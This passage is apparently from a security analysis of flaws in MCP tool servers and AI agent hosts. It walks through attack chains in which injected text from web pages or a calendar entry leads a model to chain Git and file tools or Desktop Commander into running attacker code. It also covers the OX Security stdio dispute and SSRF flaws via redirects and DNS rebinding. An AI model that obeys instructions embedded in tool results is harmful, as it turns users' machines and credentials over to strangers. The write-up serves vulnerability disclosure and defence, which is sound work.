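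1. Injected text leads the model to call `git_init` on a folder where the file-writing tool is allowed to work. The folder becomes a repository.
2. The model uses the file-writing tool to put a filter into the repository's settings and to write a second file that says which files the filter applies to.
3. The model writes a script for the filter to run, along with an ordinary file that matches the rule.
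4. The model calls `git_add` on the ordinary file. Git runs the filter, and the filter runs the script.

The Filesystem server could write text but couldn't start programs. The Git server could start only Git and had no tool for editing Git's settings. Someone reviewing either server alone could reasonably have concluded that it could not be used to run arbitrary code. That became possible only when one agent had both servers. Cyata says most setups at the time had at least one means of writing files.

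Tal told SiliconANGLE that the flaws "work out of the box", which is true of reading and overwriting files. Code execution also needed the second tool and a model that would make a series of calls for the attacker, whereas the Chrome attack needed only one call. Cyata doesn't report how often a model completed the series. Each extra call is another chance for the model to refuse or the user to notice, so this route was probably less reliable than the one Koi found.

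Removing `git_init` blocked the attack at its first step, but the filters are an intended feature of Git and still work. The later steps still seem possible if a user lets a file-writing tool change the settings of the same repository that the Git server serves. Cyata therefore advises users to check which servers they run together, as well as update the Git server. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) later reported eight similar flaws, through which settings in a repository received from someone else could run commands in seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared.

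### From "informative" to a fix

Anthropic's reviewers marked Cyata's first report "informative" within a day. HackerOne uses that label for reports that contain useful information but need no immediate fix. The table combines Cyata's dates with the release history on the *mcp-server-git* page of piwheels, a public index of software packages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Cyata reports the unchecked path and the reading of files through `git_init` |
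| 25 June | Anthropic marks the report "informative" |
| 6 July | Cyata sends a second report, with the `git_diff` flaw and code execution |
| 24 July | Anthropic reopens the case |
| 10 September | Anthropic accepts the report |
| 25 September | Version 2025.9.25 appears, without `git_init` |
| 25 November | Version 2025.11.25 appears, with the other two flaws still in it |
| 17 December | The maintainers commit a fix, and the three CVE records appear |
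| 18 December | Version 2025.12.18 appears, with the remaining fixes |
| 20 January 2026 | Cyata publishes its account |

Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reason for the first decision. The first report showed that the limit a user set with `--repository` had no effect. A possible defence of the decision is that an agent with a file-reading tool could often have read the same files anyway, but a user who sets the limit is relying on it, whether or not another tool is more permissive.

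The second report changed the outcome, presumably because it showed code execution. If so, the reviewers underrated the first two flaws by judging them without considering the other tools an agent might have. The code execution depended on `git_init`, which the first report had already covered.

Anthropic took about eight weeks to fix the extensions fully, while the last of the Git fixes came almost six months after Cyata's first report. The early dismissal explains only a month of that, and more than three months passed between Anthropic's acceptance of the report and the final release. The extensions may have been fixed faster because of the nature of their flaws, since Koi could show a single bad value running a command. Staffing or the low priority of an example server may also explain the difference. Two cases are too few to establish the cause. Repair times across many servers are better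 evidence of what is normal.

The release history shows that `git_init` was removed in September, although SiliconANGLE lists the removal among the December fixes. Users who updated in September were therefore safe from Cyata's exact route to code execution, but those who didn't could not learn of the risk from a CVE record for another twelve weeks.

It is also harder to say whose flaw this was because the maintainers committed the final fix eight days after Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's fund. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), a copy of the public record with its history of changes, lists a Linux Foundation label as the vendor from April 2026. Anthropic had published the server and handled the reports, so "Anthropic's Git server" is still the fairest name for what Cyata examined.

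The server's boundaries still had flaws after the December release. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package*, `git_add` still accepted file paths that led out of the repository, which an attacker could have used to add sensitive files from elsewhere. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.1.14. In *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out*, rulestack (2026) then reported another escape from the `--repository` limit, which lasted until version 2026.10.28. It used a `.git` file, a small text file that can point Git to a repository elsewhere.

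The maintainers had thus fixed the boundary around the repository at least three times in under a year. Each fix addressed a different way of naming a location, and the first worked for the case it covered. Path checks often need repeated fixes like this, which is a reason not to treat a recent security fix as evidence that a server has no more flaws of the same type.

### Conflicting scores and version numbers

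Each of the three Git flaws has several published severity scores, which differ mostly because they use two versions of the CVSS system. *CVE-2025-68143*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, shows GitHub's score under CVSS 4.0. GitLab used the older CVSS 3.1.

| Flaw | GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | GitLab, CVSS 3.1 | First fixed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository created in any folder (CVE-2025-68143) | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 2025.9.25 |
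| Value read as a Git option (CVE-2025-68144) | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 2025.12.18 |
| Unchecked repository path (CVE-2025-68145) | 6.4, medium | 8.1, high | 2025.12.18 |

Cyata told SiliconANGLE that the gap reflects the finer detail of CVSS 4.0. Version 4.0 rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems. GitHub recorded all the harm under "other systems", which lowers the score. Presumably it counted only the server program as the flawed system and treated the user's files as outside it.

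Such choices can change a score considerably. OSV lists the community server's argument injection at 8.7, although the flaw was very similar to the one in `git_diff` and was also scored with CVSS 4.0. Its assessors counted the overwritten files as harm to the flawed system itself and assumed that an attack needs no user action, while GitHub had assumed that it needs some. Someone comparing the two scores could easily conclude that the official server's flaw was much milder, although an attacker could do roughly the same thing with either.

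The question of user action also explains the highest score. According to OpenCVE, the path flaw received a second CVSS 3.1 score on 14 April 2026. The new score was 9.1 (critical), compared with GitLab's 8.1 (high). The two assessments differ only on whether a user has to take part. Either answer is defensible for prompt injection, because somebody usually has to give the agent a task but nobody has to click on anything suspicious.

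Some of the other discrepancies are probably errors. The Hacker News swaps the scores for CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145. A dataset by He and colleagues, which ends in February 2026, labels all three flaws critical, although the scores from GitHub and GitLab at that time ranged from 6.3 to 8.8. Koi gives the extensions a score of 8.9 without stating the CVSS version or the metric values behind it, so it would be unwise to rank the extensions against the Git server by score.

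The version numbers are easier to reconcile. MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), the official CVE record for the `git_diff` flaw, recommends updating to version 2025.12.17 "when it is released". GitLab lists 2025.12.18, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) lists both. The server's version numbers are dates, and the maintainers evidently wrote the notice on 17 December expecting a release that day, then released the update a day later as 2025.12.18. piwheels lists no version 2025.12.17, so users who try to install that version won't find it.

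### Whether attackers used the flaws

None of these accounts reports an attack on a real user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation of the `git_diff` flaw as "none" on 18 December 2025, according to MITRE, but the record had become public only a day earlier, so this is weak evidence about later months. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* also found no reports of exploitation. The records for two of the Git flaws, revised in April 2026, still showed no entry in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to OpenCVE and Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).

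The estimated chances of exploitation are low but vary between the flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which uses a statistical model to estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the near future, gave the `git_init` flaw a probability of 0.03% in April 2026, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). OpenCVE shows 6.2% for the path flaw. Because the system rates each flaw separately, it may miss the danger of a combination like the one Cyata found.

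The lack of reported attacks is somewhat reassuring, especially for the extensions, which Anthropic fixed before Koi published. But it is weaker evidence than it would be for a web server that many companies monitor. In Koi's scenario, the user sees an assistant answer a question and perhaps a browser window open. If a login key leaked a week later, the user would have little reason to connect the leak with that answer.

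The cases also don't show how common such flaws are. Koi found the same mistake in three of Anthropic's extensions, which suggests that the developers shared code or habits, but Koi doesn't say how many others it examined. Porat chose the Git server because he was curious about official servers, and researchers rarely write about servers in which they found no flaws. The two cases do show that an honest, well-funded publisher shipped this path to code execution in its own products, in one case through a single extension and in the other through a combination of servers.

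## Disputed cases: when the publisher says the behaviour is intended

Anthropic accepted the flaws in its desktop extensions and its Git server and fixed them. In early 2026, two more security companies reported that software from Anthropic would run an attacker's command, but Anthropic answered that the software was working as designed. It matters to users who was right, because they can't wait for a patch if the publisher doesn't intend to write one.

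OX Security examined the code that starts local tool servers, and LayerX examined what Claude did with a calendar entry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, OX published its findings on 15 April 2026 and described a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in MCP itself.

### What the stdio launch does

Few developers write their own code for the stdio launch, which starts a local tool server. Most can use one of the protocol's ten official software development kits (SDKs), each a library of ready-made code for a different programming language. With the Python SDK, the developer supplies a program's name and arguments, and the SDK starts that program.

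OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* contrasts two ways of filling in the record, which look roughly like this:

```
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["myapp.py"])
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

The developer decides what runs in the first line, but the values in the second come from a web form, so whoever fills in the form decides. OX objects that the SDK treats both lines alike and doesn't warn the developer.

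OX has the facts right. The Python code reproduced in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* starts the process before exchanging any messages with it and has no list of allowed programs. If the program is not a tool server, the application gets an error, but the program has already run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also promotes a security product, calls this "execute first, validate second". But that order is hard to avoid, because a client can find out whether a program supports MCP only by starting it and sending it a message. Any earlier check would have to use something else, such as the program's name or a signature on its file.

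Hackaday reported that the commands run in a shell, but the SDK code suggests otherwise. The Windows code in Model Context Protocol's *utilities* gives the operating system the program and its arguments as a list, and a copy of the TypeScript SDK's launch code, in Glama's *Codebase MCP*, turns the shell off. A semicolon in an argument would therefore normally have no special effect, unlike in the folder server. Windows may still use its own command interpreter if the chosen program is a batch file. In any case, an attacker who can choose the program can choose a shell. Here the attacker supplies the whole command, whereas in an ordinary injection flaw data breaks out of its place in a command.

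### Who chooses the command

The danger depends on where the configuration comes from. Someone who types a command into a configuration file on their own laptop could already run any program there, so the SDK gives them no new power.

The situation is different when a remote user supplies the configuration. LangFlow, which IBM owns, is a visual tool for building AI agents. Its settings page accepted a stdio configuration, and it gave a session token to any visitor who asked. A stranger could therefore run commands on an exposed copy without a password. OX reported this on 11 January 2026 and says that LangFlow's maintainers did not directly acknowledge it until 18 March.

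Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, came closer to preventing the attack. Its web page offered only connections to remote servers, but the software behind the page accepted requests for a stdio launch. OX logged in and used such a request to run a command on Letta's production servers. Although the targets are AI products, both attacks are ordinary web application attacks that do not require a language model to obey anything, so they are poor evidence about prompt injection.

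In Windsurf, an AI code editor, the agent could change the editor's configuration file. In OX's demonstration, a user visits an attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. Hidden instructions from the site then lead the agent to add a server to the file, and Windsurf starts it immediately. The flaw, CVE-2026-30615, resembles the attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension because text from a web page reaches the host through the model. OX calls the attack "zero-click", which is a slight exaggeration, since the user has to copy the prompt. OX found similar problems in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, but those tools asked for at least one approval first.

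The table shows eight of the products in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, with their status according to OX.

| Product | Who could choose the command | CVE | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach it | None assigned | No fix listed |
| Letta | A logged-in user | None assigned | Fixed on the hosted service |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed |
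| Bisheng | Anyone who registered | CVE-2026-33224 | Fixed |
| DocsGPT | A remote user | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed on the hosted service |
| Jaaz | Anyone who could reach it | CVE-2026-30616 | No fix listed |
| Upsonic | Anyone who could create a task | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Windsurf | The agent, after prompt injection | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix listed |

The advisory lists CVE numbers for twelve products. All are applications or frameworks that use the stdio launch, and none is an official SDK.

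### How OX reached its figures

OX's headline figures measure very different things: more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The download figure seems to be the sum of downloads for three packages. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which makes 152 million. Adding them counts some installations twice, because a project that depends on the SDK usually downloads it too. Automated build systems also fetch the same package repeatedly. The total shows that the code is widespread, but it doesn't measure how many people are at risk.

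OX Security found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The researchers extrapolated from those to 200,000, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. A stdio launch happens inside one machine, so an outside scan can find software that contains the launch code but can't show whether a stranger could control the command. Showing that requires a test, and OX reports running commands on six live platforms. This falls well short of flyingpenguin's statement that the researchers took over thousands of servers. The six platforms are solid evidence, but the estimate of 200,000 deserves little weight.

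### Who should check the command

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, about a month after Anthropic had donated the protocol. Anthropic still defended the design, and flyingpenguin quotes its reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose adapter connects its agent framework to MCP servers, told OX that an application's author must check untrusted input. FastMCP's maintainers replied that the stdio launch starts a process "by design".

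OX's argument starts from developers' trust in an official SDK. The researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher. They traced it first to LangChain's adapter and then to the SDK underneath, ITPro reports. Each layer passed the command on without checking it. OX also lists related flaws that other researchers had found, including one in MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), the protocol project's own testing tool. If the project's own developers can make this mistake, it is unrealistic to expect thousands of others to avoid it.

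But the SDK's Python documentation openly describes the `command` field as "The executable to run to start the server." A developer who connects that field to a web form has probably not misunderstood it. More likely, they forgot who could reach the form or, as at Letta, what the software behind it would accept. A warning would prevent some of these mistakes but not all.

OX also says, too optimistically, that a change in the SDK would have "instantly protected" millions of users. Every project would first have to adopt the new SDK, and its users would then have to update. If the new version refused arbitrary commands, any application that lets its owner add servers would need a way to turn the restriction off, and LangFlow's developers would have had the same reason to do so.

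The replies to OX rest partly on the function's purpose. A stdio launch has to be able to start programs, but that doesn't settle how safe its defaults should be. By default, the Python SDK already passes on only the environment variables (named settings that a program inherits) that its developers consider safe, and it skips certain values described in a code comment as "a security risk". The maintainers have therefore taken some responsibility for making the launch safe, and could take a little more.

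Their better argument is that only the application can identify where a command came from. The SDK receives the same word, `python`, whether the owner typed it or a stranger sent it. A reader commenting on Hackaday's article similarly argues that nobody would blame HTTP if an owner configured a web server to run a destructive program.

flyingpenguin thinks the case of Flowise, another visual agent builder, defeats this argument. Flowise's developers did check the input. They allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, and OX still got past the filter in one step, by using an option of an allowed program. This shows that it is very hard to filter commands from strangers safely, but an application doesn't have to accept them in the first place. OX's own advice is to block such input completely or let users choose only from commands prepared in advance, and Flowise could have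 done either.

Anthropic also told OX that the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". This addresses the complaint about coding agents, where a user approves an edit to the configuration file, but not the one about LangFlow, where the attacker fills in the form. Even with coding agents, the permission step helps only if users read what they approve, and OX says they could approve an edit without knowing what was in it.

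Other vendors answered that their products run the commands in a sandbox. OX agrees that this protects other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic. Both uses would harm the operator, though much less than a stolen database would.

On balance, Anthropic has the better case about where the flaw was, since the applications let strangers control a function that is plainly meant to run programs. But OX is more convincing about what the maintainers should do next, because designers have good reason to change a function that many competent teams misuse, even if each team was at fault.

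### Whether OX's remedies would work

OX suggested that developers prepare a list of allowed commands, or that the SDK require an explicit flag before it runs any other command. In its summary, OX also recommends building such a list into the SDKs.

A list of allowed program names would provide little protection, because local servers often start through general-purpose programs such as Python, which run whatever script they receive. Flowise and Upsonic both had such lists, and OX bypassed both, so OX's own findings are evidence against this version of the remedy.

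A list of complete entries, each with a program and its exact arguments, would be much stronger. The user would pick "calendar server" from a menu without supplying any part of the command. This would suit a hosted service such as Letta, but not a desktop application whose owner wants to add an unlisted server.

The flag would look like `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` in the developer's code. It would make the risky places easy to find in a code review, and some developers would stop to ask why they needed it, though it would not prevent an attack by itself. But any application that reads its list of servers from a file is using values its developer didn't write, so Claude Desktop, most code editors and LangFlow would all have to set the flag, and developers would soon copy it without thinking. It would still be worth adding, because it would take the maintainers little work.

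Hosted services would gain more from a setting that turns off stdio launches. Letta's web page already left out the stdio option, and this setting would also have blocked stdio requests that bypassed the page. It wouldn't help Windsurf, which has to start local servers to be useful. Windsurf should instead prevent its agent from editing the configuration file unless the user has seen and approved the change.

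OX advises users to install servers only from official directories. This may keep out impostors, but it doesn't address a weakness that OX says is in the official SDKs. OX also sells a product that detects unsafe uses of the stdio launch, which gives it some incentive to describe the problem as universal.

### A calendar entry that became a command

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (9 February 2026) describes a setup in which the user has connected Claude Desktop to Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the user's machine.

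1. The attacker puts an event named "Task Management" in the user's calendar. Its description contains instructions to download some code and run it.
2. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it".
3. Claude reads the event through the calendar connector and treats the description as the task.
4. Claude calls Desktop Commander, which downloads the attacker's code and runs it.

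The instructions were in plain language and were not hidden or disguised. LayerX says the attack works reliably but does not give the number of trials or explain how it arrived at its figures of 10,000 active users and 50 affected extensions.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem, telling LayerX that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the user must have installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX describes the attack as needing no confirmation. Both accounts can be true, because a user who has given standing permission sees no request during the attack.

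Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 himself. That score is hard to justify because the attack needs a particular pair of tools, a standing permission and a very vague request, and a 10 is meant for flaws that can be exploited without such conditions.

In the attack LayerX found, the calendar connector returned the event's text correctly, and Desktop Commander ran a command, which is its purpose. Even a perfect rewrite of both would not stop the attack, whereas escaping one value was enough to fix Anthropic's Chrome extension. The problem was that text from a calendar, which strangers can often write in, could trigger a command on the host without anyone checking it. LayerX did not find an injection flaw in a tool server.

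Anthropic still bears some responsibility, because it makes the application that connects the two tools and decides when to ask for approval. The outside experts in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) disagreed about how much Anthropic could do. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, said that agents exist to chain actions together and that companies should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, replied that Anthropic had built a sandbox for Claude Code, its coding agent, but then shipped the desktop extensions without one.

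Lambros's point is the stronger one because an agent can chain actions and still ask before it runs a command that came from outside text. Paz told CSO Online that three rival products, from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, ask when an action goes beyond the user's instructions. The comparison is LayerX's own, but if it is accurate, Anthropic could have designed its product differently. Paz also estimated that a fix would take weeks of redesign, which may help explain why Anthropic declined.

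Anthropic advised being as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. That is sensible but incomplete. People usually judge a program by what it does when they use it. With an MCP server, they also have to consider what a stranger could make it do through the agent's other tools, and few people installing a calendar connector will think of that.

### What has changed since

Anthropic responded to OX mainly by changing its documentation. According to ITPro, Anthropic says in its revised security policy to use stdio adapters with caution, and leaves developers responsible for securing their code. In September 2026, the Python SDK still accepted any command and had no unsafe flag.

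The protocol's maintainers have since described the limits of the stdio launch more clearly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that the launch "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can run any code as soon as the client starts it. It leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. The passage fairly describes the risk between a client and its server, but it doesn't cover OX's complaint, which was about a third party who can choose which program the client starts.

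The protocol is moving in the same direction. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the July 2026 revision shifts security enforcement from the protocol to developers and their servers. Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, considers this shift more important than the technical improvements that most coverage discussed.

IBM, by contrast, treated checking commands as its own job. Its bulletin of 31 July 2026, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, lists a flaw in how Langflow checked the command field of an MCP configuration (CVE-2026-17623, rated 8.8). IBM told users to update to version 1.11.0. The same bulletin covers two filters that missed dangerous inputs. OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) lists another incomplete filter, in the code that starts stdio servers, with a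 score of 9.8. Langflow's developers, like Flowise's, had tried to list every dangerous input but missed some.

Langflow's automatic login took longer to fix. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* describes how anyone who could reach a copy of Langflow could get an administrator's token that lasted a year. Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026) explains that later fixes shortened the token's life but still gave one to anonymous visitors. On 28 October, IBM disclosed this flaw as CVE-2026-93680, with a score of 9.8. Version 1.13.0, released six days before the bulletin, turned automatic login off by default.

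The October bulletin also weakens OX's account of Langflow. It includes a second flaw with a score of 9.8, CVE-2026-110186, through which a visitor with the administrator's session could add Python code to a workflow and have Langflow run it. This route doesn't use the stdio launch, so a stricter SDK would have closed one way into an exposed copy of Langflow but left others open to a stranger with an administrator's session.

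Real attackers have also used other routes. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig watched one attacker target a Langflow server through two flaws in June 2026. One was a code injection flaw, and the other let a logged-in user run someone else's workflow. Neither involved the stdio launch. The attacker used the second flaw to send hijacked workflows a prompt asking for their API keys. Trent found no confirmed attacks through the two critical October flaws as of early November, but attackers had already used an older Langflow flaw that also needed no login in ransomware campaigns.

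## The same flaw in servers from Google, a bank and governments

Publishers were more responsive to Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, than to OX or LayerX. By October 2026, five organisations had fixed flaws that he had reported in their tool servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five flaws were server-side request forgery (SSRF), the type found in Markdownify.

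Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake.

### What the server fails to check

A tool that reads web pages has to send requests to the addresses it is given, and the flaw appears when the server doesn't check where those addresses lead. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a simple case in *CVE-2026-81093* (2026), where the tool `get-html-skeleton` checked only that an address started with http or https and had valid syntax. It didn't check the hostname or the IP address behind it, so a caller could have it fetch a page from a private network and return the contents.

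Mohiuddin explained the mechanism in a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which lists him under the surname Syed. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) names three targets: any service on the internal network, a program on the host that accepts connections only from the same machine, and the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where a rented cloud machine can collect its own login credentials.

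An attacker can get past a server that only refuses those addresses when they appear in the argument. With DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain name resolves to a harmless public address when the server checks it, then to an internal one when the server connects. With a redirect, a permitted site sends the server to an internal address, and the server's web library follows automatically. The draft therefore tells developers to check the IP address when the server connects and again after every redirect.

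### Google's toolbox and its redirects

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and also to ordinary web services. A developer defines each connection once, in a configuration file, as Google's *Integrations* explains. This seems to settle where requests can go, because the model supplies only details such as part of the path. Here is an invented example:

```
configured address:  https://reports.example.com
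honest path:         /2026/october
attacker's path:     /go?to=http://10.0.0.5/staff
```

Suppose the reports site has an open redirect, a `/go` page that forwards visitors to whatever address follows `to=`. The toolbox contacts the right site, which redirects it to 10.0.0.5, an address on the private network. The toolbox then fetches the staff page from there.

Google disclosed the flaw on 31 July 2026 as CVE-2026-14540. The CVE Program's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding it. The toolbox cleaned the values it received, but its web client did not restrict redirects or check the target's IP address. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists 35 releases in that range. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and a guard against DNS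 rebinding.

Google scored the flaw at 8.0 (high) under CVSS 4.0. It assumed that an attack needs no special conditions, which seems a little harsh, since the redirect route works only if the connected service will forward the request. But Google also lowered the score because nobody had reported exploitation. It counted all the harm against the toolbox and none against the systems behind it, whereas GitHub did the reverse for the Git server.

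Four days earlier, Google had disclosed another SSRF flaw in the same toolbox. According to OSV's entry for CVE-2026-16481 (2026), a tool for reading medical records accepted the address of the next page of results and attached an access token to every request, whatever the destination. An attacker who supplied the address of their own machine would receive the token and might be able to use it to read patients' records. The tool needed to send its token only to the service that issued the records. A filter against private IP addresses would not have helped, because the attacker's machine can have a public address.

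### How JPMorgan's change removed a safe property

JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. Mohiuddin found that one checked the address against a list of approved domains, while the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller. The bank's disclosure team confirmed the finding, which Mohiuddin rates as medium severity, and deployed a fix. Stanciuc takes these details from Mohiuddin's own account.

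A tool can accept an address without opening the page. AWS Labs' *AWS Documentation MCP Server* has a tool that takes the address of a documentation page and recommends further reading. A server can do that by looking the address up in an index, where an unfamiliar address would return no results. Stanciuc doesn't say which AWS project JPMorgan used, but the same reasoning applies to any tool that uses an address only as an identifier.

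This kind of safety is easy to lose because no code enforces it. The original developers had no reason to write an address filter or a test for one, so a later developer can add a fetch without removing a filter or breaking a test. The new tool also works correctly for every legitimate request. To catch the flaw, a reviewer would have to notice that the argument now has a new use and consider what a malicious value could do.

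The approved list in the other tool suggests that someone on the team knew about the risk. The protection had to cover every vulnerable place, as did the escaping in Anthropic's AppleScript sample.

JPMorgan's server was open source, and J.P. Morgan's *Model Context Protocol* describes a tool, probably the same server, for outside developers who use the bank's payment services. It was therefore more an official connector than an internal one. But companies that build internal connectors from open-source code make the same kind of change, usually with no outside researcher reading the result. Auditing the original project would reveal little about a fetch that their own staff added.

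### Addresses from settings and published data

Weaviate's Google module had a setting that let a caller specify the endpoint, the address of the service to contact. Weaviate fixed this by accepting only hosts that belong to Google's programming interfaces. That is stricter than blocking private addresses, and it suits a module that has no reason to contact any other host.

DINUM's server gives agents access to France's open-data platform, and it fetched addresses supplied by people who publish data there. An attacker may therefore not need prompt injection. Someone able to publish an entry could include an internal address, and an innocent question about that entry could lead the server to fetch that address. The software listing *datagouv* describes the server as read-only, usable without a login, and maintained by the platform's own team. "Read-only" is accurate for the public data, but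 it doesn't limit which machines the server can contact.

### Why a place inside the network is valuable

An outsider can't reach a company's server at a private address such as 10.0.0.5, because private addresses work only within their own network. An internal connector is already on that network. Suppose a company uses one to read pages from its staff wiki, and a customer's support ticket contains an instruction to read the page at 10.0.0.5 instead. If the model follows the instruction and the connector has the flaw, the connector sends the request from a machine that the internal service accepts. Many internal services require no password because their owners assume that only staff can reach them. The attacker still needs a way to get the response out, such as a reply that the agent posts to the ticket.

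The same code is less useful to an attacker elsewhere. On a home laptop, it might reach the router and a few local programs. On a vendor's cloud, it reaches the vendor's systems, not the customer's. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane*, a summary of a security conference talk, notes that tool servers often run with production credentials and network access, yet companies rarely assess them as infrastructure. Those credentials and that network access largely determine how much damage an SSRF flaw can do.

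Pillar Security found a similar flaw in the server for the monitoring software Grafana and described it this way: "The caller provides the instruction and the server provides the reach." SC Media reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-19516, has a severity score of 9.1. A caller could put an address in a request header to choose where the server sent a request, and could also choose that request's method and content. The server then returned the response to the caller.

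Control over the HTTP method matters on Amazon's cloud because the newer version of its metadata service gives credentials only to a program that first sends a PUT request for a temporary token and then presents that token. A tool that can only fetch pages can't request the token. The Grafana server could request and present it, and Pillar obtained the cloud credentials in some test setups, though it notes that not every Grafana deployment could reach the metadata service.

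Pillar also found that the server accepted any session ID in the right format, including ones it had never issued. An attacker who could reach the server could therefore exploit it without logging in or manipulating a model. Grafana fixed the SSRF flaw and added optional token protection for the session ID problem. It considered the token protection an improvement, not a vulnerability fix.

### When SSRF can lead to code execution

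In an SSRF attack, the server runs only its own code but sends a request to the wrong place, so SSRF is not code execution. The US agency CISA rated the technical impact of Google's flaw as "total", which could be misleading, because the record describes unauthorised requests but no way to run commands.

An SSRF flaw can be a step towards code execution. The request might reach an internal service that runs any code it receives, if the attacker controls enough of the request. Stolen cloud credentials may also let an attacker start machines or replace programs. Both routes depend on the network around the server, so two companies running the same version can face very different risks.

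Aviatrix describes how an attacker could run code through `mcp-atlassian` by combining SSRF (CVE-2026-27826) with a second flaw in the same server, path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads out of the intended folder. With both flaws, an attacker can make a server download a file from the attacker's machine and save it where the host will later run it. The TROOPERS summary also reports full code execution in an Atlassian server with more than four million downloads. `mcp-atlassian` is a community project, not Atlassian's own connector. The security company Bishop Fox uses the same project in *Otto Support* to show how one mishandled address can lead to code execution on a developer's laptop.

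### Rapid7 and the US federal servers

Press accounts of Mohiuddin's work don't agree on whose servers he tested. Stanciuc's list of five fixes includes Tangerang but not the security company Rapid7. A Russian report published four days later, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), leaves out Tangerang and adds Rapid7 and the US federal government. It says Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7 and was fixed in September. The lists are compatible if Rapid7 was a separate case, but the Russian report doesn't make clear whether Rapid7's flaw was SSRF.

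The federal cases are less certain. According to Stanciuc, Mohiuddin told readers that five US federal servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings. An open finding can be a confirmed flaw that hasn't been fixed or a report that nobody has assessed. The Russian report says Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks on systems connected with the federal government, but it mentions no federal fix. Until an agency confirms the five cases, they shouldn't be counted alongside Google's flaw, for which Google has published a record.

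The two accounts also explain the attacks differently. The Russian one focuses on an agent that passes a malicious instruction to a second agent, which follows it because it trusts the first. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting when the instruction crosses from one communication standard to another, and *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes three such scenarios. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers it a form of prompt injection. Google's flaw could be exploited without a second agent, so the fixes are evidence that servers make unsafe requests, not that attacks spread between agents.

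### How far the prediction held

Mohiuddin wrote that finding the mistake at a cloud giant, a bank and a national government was "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The cases support him on one point, that a shared library would not explain all of the flaws. JPMorgan's flaw cannot have come from the AWS code, which didn't have it, and the others arose through redirects at Google, a setting at Weaviate and published data at DINUM.

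Other people have found the flaw too. Syed's draft cites their public reports about a web-fetching server in the protocol's own repository and about Microsoft's browser-automation server, which may have access to a user's browser profile, including sites where the user is logged in. Halo Security lists an SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-15643, in AWS's server for its health-records service.

The pattern may also arise because, as the draft points out, servers tend to trust a tool's arguments as if the application had already vetted them. Web libraries commonly follow redirects by default, so the quickest way to write a fetch tool is also unsafe. The draft overstates the problem when it says that MCP has no binding security requirements, at least for the July specification, which requires servers to validate all inputs. But a developer could check only an address's syntax and think that satisfied the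 rule.

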